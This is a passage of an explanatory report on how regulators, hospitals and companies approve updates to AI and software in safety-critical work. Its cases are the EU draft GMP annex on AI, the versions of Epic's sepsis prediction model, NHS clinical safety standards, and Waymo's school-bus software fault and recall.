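The draft excludes adaptive models, which keep learning during use, and probabilistic models, whose output can vary for the same input, from critical uses. It also excludes generative AI and large language models from these uses. Companies may use generative models for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

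The consultation closed in October 2025 after about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in a talk that one of the main themes was that the annex should not ban particular technologies outright, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. At a meeting with regulators in February 2026, industry associations asked for the option to use generative AI even in critical applications, within a robust risk-based framework.

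The industry argues that a model's danger depends more on what it does than on how it works. Drapeau, who has experience of sterile manufacturing, says a language model that finds and summarises old deviation reports for a human investigator needs much less evidence behind it than one that determines the cause of a deviation. Drug makers are also used to variable processes. Tests that measure a drug's strength on living cells never give exactly the same result twice, and people's work varies too. Factories manage this variation with limits, monitoring, training and named responsibility, and they could in principle do the same for a model.

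The draft gives no reasons for the exclusion, but most of the regulators' case follows from Drapeau's account of validation. Test results are useful only if the system in use later is sufficiently like the one the factory tested. An adaptive model keeps changing, so a pass is weak evidence of how it will behave even a few days later.

Drapeau adds four difficulties for generative models. A manufacturer usually cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot show that the data excluded its test cases. The model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it reached that answer. The model can assign a high probability to a false statement. And a supplier that hosts the model may alter it without the manufacturer noticing, in which case the manufacturer never applies the change control clause.

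The argument is stronger against adaptive models than against generative ones. A model that sometimes gives two answers for the same vial still has a detection rate, which the factory can measure with more tests. A company can keep a language model fixed by running a downloadable one on its own computers. It can also test the model on records written after training ended, and the draft accepts test data collected then. Those steps would not make the model's explanations or confidence scores reliable, and the draft relies on both. Under the draft, someone is supposed to review the features behind a model's decisions, and a model may have to mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is low.

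The usual answer to that remaining problem is to have a person check the model's outputs. The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision and the company monitors how consistently that person performs. In the most critical cases, the person may have to check every output. But the quality team in Bhandari's example approved every output and still missed the pattern, so a reviewer is a weak substitute for testing.

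American regulators have not set the same limit. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes a seven-step process for judging whether a model is credible for a defined use, which Drapeau contrasts with the European approach of validating the model. The FDA does insist on human responsibility. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit, the department that must approve such documents under US rules.

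### The 2026 workshop and the unfinished text

EMA held a workshop in response to the objections. In May 2026 Cuddy told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and toward an assessment of a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and of how far a company could reduce the risks.

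Experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on 1 July. Speakers from industry associations led all six topics, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

The questions that EMA sent out in advance, published in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, focus on guardrails, the controls meant to prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. Several concern updates, including how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model is retrained and how a manufacturer that uses a cloud service can still see the supplier's changes. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. A yes would support a narrower ban that listed forbidden decisions instead of forbidden technologies.

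Drapeau interprets the workshop as a sign that the ban may not survive, and acknowledges that this is his own inference. EMA said it was still considering the consultation results.

In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, and EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) has the group sending a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of that year. By June expected publication had slipped to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article. For now, a factory with a retrained vial model has to follow the existing annex on computerised systems. The software vendor Scilife points out that under those rules the factory must already treat a supplier's replacement of the detection model as a controlled change,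 even if the operator's screen looks the same.

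## Hospitals, which must approve a supplier's new version

When a supplier updates a hospital's prediction model, the hospital is in much the same position as a drug factory whose supplier replaces its inspection software. The hospital's staff did not build the new version, but they will act on its output. Even if a regulator has approved the change, someone at the hospital has to decide whether the new version suits the hospital's patients and when to switch it on.

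The best-documented example is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The model can fail by missing cases, or by raising so many false alarms that nurses stop responding.

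### The first version

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders had properly evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

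Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis that the model caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

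Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which one of the researchers said wasn't wrong, but the codes are imprecise and don't capture what matters to a hospital or its patients, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another problem, found in a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults. The model looked accurate if the evaluation included scores from after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspected it. Before that point, the model did no better than chance. An engineer could easily miss this because the later scores are valid data, but a ward doctor would ask whether the alert arrived in time to be useful.

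Hospitals also could not rely on each other's results. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The redesigned version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees and was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Each hospital can also tune it on data from its own past patients, whereas version 1 used the same fixed weights at every hospital.

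In the main evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after each had switched to version 2. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the study.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
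|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 kept running in the background, and version 2 outperformed it at every site and threshold. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2's results were also consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. By contrast, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) found that Epic's earlier tools generally performed worse in outside studies than in Epic's own reports. The review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients, according to TechTarget.

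The update is a real improvement, but the headline figures overstate its performance. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis patients at Michigan, so a model that catches 60 per cent of the rest catches only about 42 per cent of the total.

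The AUC in the table also treats each hospital visit as one case, although the model may score a patient dozens of times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from Tufts, reports an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each score counts separately. Counting each score separately also lowers the share of correct alarms from 14.5 to 4 per cent. Nurses have to respond to individual alerts, so the lower figures are closer to what they experience on the ward.

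These studies measured only how well the two versions predict, so they don't show that either one saves lives. All four health systems in the larger study had tuned version 2 before using it, so its results are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a hospital that installs it untuned.

### What the hospital has to decide

The hospital first has to test the new version on its own patients. It can run version 2 on past records that it did not use for tuning and compare the results with version 1's. Clinicians have to choose the definition of sepsis and decide how late an alert can come and still count.

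Someone must then set the alert threshold. A hospital cannot copy another hospital's threshold, because Michigan would need 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory catches at 37. It also cannot keep its old threshold, because on the new scale Michigan's alert level of 6 from the 2021 study would catch more than 60 per cent of cases but raise more false alarms.

The threshold also determines how much work the alerts create for nurses. Michigan's figures imply that version 2 would flag roughly 50 patients a day at the 60 per cent setting, about seven of whom would develop sepsis. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each patient, the checks would take more than eight hours of nursing time a day, not counting repeat alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest silencing repeats for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. A head nurse, unlike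 Epic, knows whether the wards can spare the time.

Staff need to know what has changed, since their experience of the old scores may now mislead them (the problem of update opacity). The most important thing to teach is probably the first-hour gap, when the model has not yet produced a usable score. A nurse who sees no alert for a new arrival during this time may conclude that the patient is at low risk.

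The date of the switch affects both safety and the quality of the evidence. A hospital would be unwise to change models in the week when new junior doctors start. It should also decide how long to run the two versions side by side. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off. This biases the comparison in favour of the live model. Its alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, they can make the model's predictions look correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is some reassurance. If a hospital runs version 2 silently before the switch, the bias favours version 1 instead, so the evidence for version 2 is stronger if it still performs better.

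### England's two safety standards

In England, a clinician has to sign off on such a system, which neither the FDA nor the EU's AI Act requires. The rules are in two standards introduced in 2009. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. The current versions date from 2018, when their scope grew to include medical devices.

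Under both standards, the organisation keeps a hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could harm a patient and the measures against each. It also writes a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must share its safety case report with the buyer, including any controls it expects the buyer to carry out. The buyer must then assess the risks in its own setting.

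If an English hospital were replacing version 1 of the sepsis model with version 2, its hazard log might include these entries.

| What could go wrong | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse takes a missing score as a good sign | No reliable score in the first hour without a blood count | The screen shows "not yet scored"; nurses screen new arrivals by hand |
| Too many missed cases or false alarms | The hospital keeps its old threshold | Clinicians set a new one from local records before the switch |
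| Nurses stop responding to alerts | Most flagged patients do not have sepsis | Repeats silenced for eight hours; monthly check of response times |
| Accuracy falls after a cancer ward opens | The hospital tuned the model on a different mix of patients | New test whenever the mix changes |

The clinical safety officer reviews the risks, makes sure the organisation manages them before deployment, and gives what NHS England's consultation questions call "clinical sign-off". The officer must be a registered health or care professional. The *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) of ELFT, a mental health trust in East London, also requires suitable experience and knowledge of risk management. It gives the officer a seat on the board that reviews system changes, the safety case and the hazard log. A hospital's officer is independent of the supplier, but not of hospital managers, who may want the new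 system running by a certain date.

The ELFT policy defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe for a given use, in a given environment, "at a defined point" in its life. A new version, a new threshold or a move to another ward takes the system past that point. The officer must then return to the hazard log and judge whether the old argument still holds. DCB0160 covers maintenance as well as first deployment, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

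NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but the current legal duty is only to "have regard to" them. Focus groups held in 2025 reported that compliance varied and that the means of enforcing it were insufficient. They also reported that the standards did not adequately cover AI, monitoring after deployment, or software that suppliers update in short cycles. If a supplier issues a new version every two weeks, an officer who reopens the whole case each time will have little time for other work.

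NHS England has been reviewing both standards since December 2024. Its public consultation, which closed on 11 September 2026, asked whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements and whether experienced people who are not registered professionals should be allowed to become safety officers. The second change would make officers easier to recruit, but the person signing off might then not be a clinician. Parliament has meanwhile strengthened the law so that future versions of the standards can carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to suppliers.

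### How many American hospitals test their models

The United States has no equivalent of the safety officer, but surveys give a rough idea of what hospitals do on their own. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey in which 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive models within their patient records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 71 per cent had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on local data, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. The share that had tested all or most of them for bias, meaning unequal performance between groups of patients, rose from 44 to 57 per cent, though practice varied widely among hospitals.

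| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Tests all or most for accuracy | Tests all or most for bias | Monitors all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey to count hospitals that did all three checks on most or all of their models. Just under half of the users did all three, and about a third did none.

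These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital in a large group could answer yes because the group had tested the model on data from its other hospitals. The survey did not ask whether hospitals test again when the supplier sends a new version.

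Responsibility is also unclear. In 74 per cent of hospitals, several people or bodies were accountable for evaluating models. The most common was a committee or task force for predictive AI, which 66 per cent had, followed by department heads. The survey included no question about who could refuse a release.

Hospitals skip testing for reasons that include cost, a lack of technical skill and the absence of any financial reward, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Shortages of money and skill are worst in small and rural hospitals. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) reports that many rural hospitals lack the patients, expertise and money to adapt or maintain models. In a commercial survey of 182 hospital leaders reported by Advisory Board (2025), small hospitals gave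 a median of 2.3 per cent of their IT quality or safety budgets, which are presumably smaller overall, to AI governance, compared with 6.8 per cent in large systems.

### Does every hospital need its own review?

Local review can duplicate a lot of work. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the sepsis model, and much of the work is the same if each organisation evaluates it separately. Hospitals also use AI for more than sepsis. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals with AI used it for an average of nine of the 16 purposes in a 2025 survey. If each purpose had its own tool and each tool had two significant updates a year, a hospital would face a review about every three weeks. A large system can share that work among many hospitals, but a remote hospital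 with 20 beds has to take the same few clinicians off the wards each time.

Small hospitals also have too few patients for a reliable test, a problem that more staff would not solve. If a hospital admits 500 patients a year and 3 per cent of them develop sepsis, it has 15 cases. If the model catches nine of them, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 80 per cent.

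The burden may leave patients with the worse model. In August 2025, nearly three years after version 2 came out, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues do not explain why, and some may have had good reasons. But a hospital that can't spare anyone to tune and test the new version will find it easiest to do nothing, so the old model stays in use without anyone having decided to keep it.

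One proposal is a shared assurance service, in which a laboratory or regional network tests each new version for many hospitals. It could work like the four-site study, in which each health system ran the same analysis on its own records and the researchers combined the results without moving patient data between sites. If ten small hospitals pooled their results this way, they would have 150 sepsis cases instead of 15, and the plausible range for a measured rate of 60 per cent would narrow to between 52 and 67 per cent. The hospitals would have to be similar, and somebody other than the supplier should pay for the tests.

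In England, buyers already share part of the work, because they can all use the one safety case that the manufacturer writes. NHS England consulted on how to apply the standards when many organisations deploy similar technology, how to support small organisations, and whether certifying products or suppliers would help.

Certification would suit the sepsis model less well than a product that is identical everywhere, because hospitals that tune version 2 on their own patients end up with slightly different models, and each needs its own threshold. A shared laboratory could find the first-hour gap once and warn every hospital, but it would need each hospital's data to work out how many of its sepsis patients the gap affects. The share is 30 per cent at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory, and it depends on how quickly each hospital draws blood and gets the results back. Local clinicians therefore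 still have to decide whether the new version is safe to use on their wards.

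## Waymo's driverless cars and the release of new driving software

Nobody outside Waymo can decline a new release of its driving software, whereas a hospital can leave its supplier's new sepsis model switched off. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, writes the software, approves each release, owns the cars and sells driverless rides in them. In autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo traced the behaviour to a recent release and installed a fix, but the violations continued.

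### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo reviews a new version before deploying a safety-relevant software update, entering a new area or introducing a new type of vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all work for Waymo, describes the review most fully and lists twelve acceptance criteria.

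| Criterion | What Waymo judges |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an attentive human driver |
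| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops and slowing, stranded cars, delays to other traffic |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and violation rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
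| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every bug in scope, assuming the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low" and resolved it on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars in service finds new dangers and leads to action |

The evidence on a candidate release comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and from records of earlier releases that behave similarly. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then signs off on the release. It also approves the targets in advance and decides how fast the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the cars may drive and in which cities.

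This procedure is more orderly than the one OpenAI described for ChatGPT in April 2025, because Waymo sets its targets before the review and gives the decision to a particular body. But the board weighs the twelve criteria together, and none of them automatically blocks a release, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has stopped a deployment. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test automated driving systems, found that they similarly combine measurements with engineering judgement and have no universal threshold.

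All of this is Waymo's own account. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the criteria are. Certified safety experts who did not develop the approval methods lead the work on Waymo's safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. They are independent of the teams whose work they examine, but not of Waymo.

### The release of 20 August 2025

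According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the 20 August software release introduced the school bus fault and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

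The feature had been harmless until its inputs changed, much as a familiar sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX became dangerous once MCAS relied on it. The fault also involved two of Waymo's criteria, because a car that waits too long does badly on impeded progress and one that moves too soon breaks a rule of the road. Waymo did not say in the filing whether its pre-release tests had included a car waiting close to a stopped school bus.

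The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, and the company found it through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it and past the stop arm, close to children getting off. News reports of that incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

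In October Waymo's engineers noticed that the company's cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. The update reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The company reported no rollback to the earlier software and no limit on its service in the meantime.

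On 2 December the Safety Board reviewed the matter, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It involved no new software because the remedy was the update Waymo had finished installing in November.

### Violations before and after the fix

The best public count of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses comes from the Austin Independent School District in Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, listed 19 violations since the school year began in August. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had updated its software. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue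 to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

| Period | Violations in Austin | State of the software |
|---|---|---|
| August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | Before the fix |
| 5 to 20 November | 5 | Fix reaching cars until 17 November |
| 20 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | Fix on all cars |
| After mid-January | At least 1, on 25 March | Waymo reports further improvements, without dates |

The five November violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. The later violations are stronger evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports that one on 1 December led the district's police chief to conclude that the changes "did not resolve the issue". Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes the March case, in which children were boarding the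 bus.

The rate may still have fallen. The district had been recording about 1.5 violations a week, and the five after 20 November occurred over eight weeks that included the Christmas holidays. With such small numbers, and no count of how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to the software.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the period after the fix was much longer, so the rate of incidents may have fallen. For example, if there were ten incidents in the three months before a fix and eleven in the year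 after it, most would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual change in rate because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed, but it could lead to a wider recall.

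Waymo may have repaired only one of several causes, which would explain the later violations. The company linked only 12 citations to the August fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, though some may not have led to a citation. Atlanta's schools counted nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), and a release dated 20 August cannot explain any that happened before it. Waymo gave a different reason for the filmed incident in Atlanta. It said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

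A violation on 12 January 2026 had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix, which stopped the software from putting other vehicles' progress ahead of waiting for the bus, could not have prevented the worker's mistake. A review limited to the driving software would miss this danger, because the system in use also includes the remote workers, the questions they receive and the car's response to a mistaken reply.

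### What the school district asked for

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company had made deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. One of the recordings behind the demand shows a car driving past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

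On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo did not stop. The district's police chief told CNN that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined", according to Futurism's *Straight Bussin*. The district could record violations and threaten legal action, but it had no authority over the release.

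Yet the district had asked for the kind of restriction that Waymo's Safety Board can impose when it approves a release. Favarò and colleagues describe limits on operating conditions, mileage and location as ways to control the risk of new software. The board could have decided that the current version was not ready to drive during the hours when children board buses.

Waymo had a reasonable argument against such a broad restriction. Keeping its cars off the road for eight hours a day would have sent many passengers to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and on 12 January five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. If Waymo's cars crash less often than other cars, the restriction could have caused more injuries than it prevented. A narrower restriction, such as routing cars away from bus stops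 at pick-up times, would have disrupted the service less. Waymo would have needed the district's bus routes and timetables to design it, and there is no record of either side proposing it.

The district's condition for lifting the restriction was also impractical, because no test can guarantee that a car will never break a rule. A usable acceptance criterion would set a maximum failure rate per encounter with a stopped bus. A rate per mile would be misleadingly low, because most miles are driven nowhere near a school bus. In October 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or about 26 million in the 13 weeks covered by the district's letter. Austin's 19 violations come to fewer than one per million miles of that total. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure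 needed to calculate a rate per encounter.

### Whose expertise entered the decision

According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's review draws on engineering, product, operations, safety and legal staff, and subject specialists write the requirements that the software must meet. They do not mention anyone who runs school transport or drives a school bus. Waymo may have consulted such people privately, but the Austin district's known contribution came after the August release had gone wrong.

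A bus driver could have told reviewers that a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, so a car that stays stopped is not holding it up. A requirement based on this would have ruled out the behaviour Waymo later had to correct, and the driver could have helped get the situation into the tests. But engineers would not have learned from the driver that their new predictions could trigger the behaviour, so the review would also have needed knowledge of the software.

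In early December, after the fix was on every car, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The session may have been meant to collect data rather than to pass or fail the software, and it was too short to prove much. Even if each car had met a bus once a minute without an error, the 480 encounters would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one in 160.

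The district also defined the problem differently from Waymo's engineers, who looked for the cause of one fault and removed it. The district counted every car that passed a stopped bus, whatever the reason, and NHTSA's request for information used a similarly broad definition. A release review using the district's measure would have kept the problem open until the cars no longer did this. Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, also concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the issue. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

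### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded in December 2025 that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). He also said in the statement that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. In November 2026 the company said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That period includes the summer holidays, and some violations may have gone uncited, but the record is better than the previous autumn's.

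Waymo also claims 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91 per cent fewer that cause serious injury, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The company gets such figures by comparing crashes per mile:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per million miles ÷ human drivers' crashes per million miles)

If Waymo's cars had 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4, the reduction would be 80 per cent. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It estimates the human rate from police records and traffic volumes in the areas where it operates, and raises the estimate to allow for unreported crashes. The comparison therefore depends partly on that adjustment and on how well the human mileage matches the streets and conditions Waymo's cars drive in. Waymo's employees do the main analysis, although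 outsiders can check the crash reports.

The claimed differences are large enough that moderate errors in the estimate for human drivers would not remove them. They are much less informative about deaths, because human drivers in the United States have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and Waymo's fleet had only just passed 100 million miles in July 2025.

Waymo's crash record also does not show whether its cars are safe around school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the August fault, so the violations did not change its crash rate. A car that usually avoids pedestrians may still be dangerous at a bus stop, where a child can step out from behind the bus. Waymo wrote in its recall filing that its pedestrian-detection sensors kept working while its cars passed the buses. This lowers the risk, but even a car that detects a child immediately needs distance to stop.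 In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, although Waymo said that its technology detected the child immediately. No school bus appears to have been involved.

### Audited updates and American self-certification

No federal official had to approve the August release. American car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and those standards include no test of how well software drives. In aviation, the FAA can let a manufacturer's employees grant approval on its behalf, but cars have no equivalent federal approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, fine a company that withholds information, and order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

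States can add their own checks. On 21 November 2025, the day after the Austin district's letter, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an amendment adding a new operating area to Waymo's deployment permit. Such permits govern where and under what conditions the cars may drive, but the company decides on routine software releases.

By contrast, UN Regulation No. 156, which dates from 2020, requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, meaning a documented procedure for preparing, checking and recording updates. A government approval authority, or a technical body working for it, audits the system and certifies it for up to three years. The European Union has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

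For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the new software affects any approved characteristic, such as braking or steering, and whether it adds or alters functions. If an approved characteristic changes, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The manufacturer must also keep a record of software versions and tell the vehicle's user about the update. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not protect against a version that installs correctly but drives badly.

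The regulation might not have stopped a release like Waymo's. The authority audits the procedure, but the manufacturer makes the first assessment of each update. The manufacturer might judge that a change in how the software predicts traffic affects nothing the authority has approved. The regulation also does not require a domain expert to take part. Its advantage over the American system is that an outside body checks the procedure in advance and can examine the manufacturer's reasons later.

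How many problems the assessment finds depends on what the authority originally approved. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts this with softer requirements, such as aiming for steady movement within the lane to avoid confusing other road users. A manufacturer needs a convincing argument as well as test results to show that a vehicle meets such general requirements.

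The UN's vehicle forum has also been preparing rules for automated driving in general and plans to adopt them in June 2026. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service. The forum prepared a parallel text for countries that rely on self-certification, including the United States, where it would take effect only if NHTSA wrote it into American rules.

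## Chemical and nuclear plants, where every change needs authorisation

An American chemical plant can alter its process without asking a federal regulator, much as an American car company can release new driving software. But the plant must first follow a written procedure, and someone must authorise the change. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced this duty for plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) states that the purpose is to prevent chemical accidents or limit their consequences for employees. Nuclear plants can also approve many of their own changes, but a separate rule determines when they need their regulator's permission.

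Neither rule mentions AI, so a plant has to work out how rules written for pipes, pumps and procedures apply to retraining a model.

### The process safety rule

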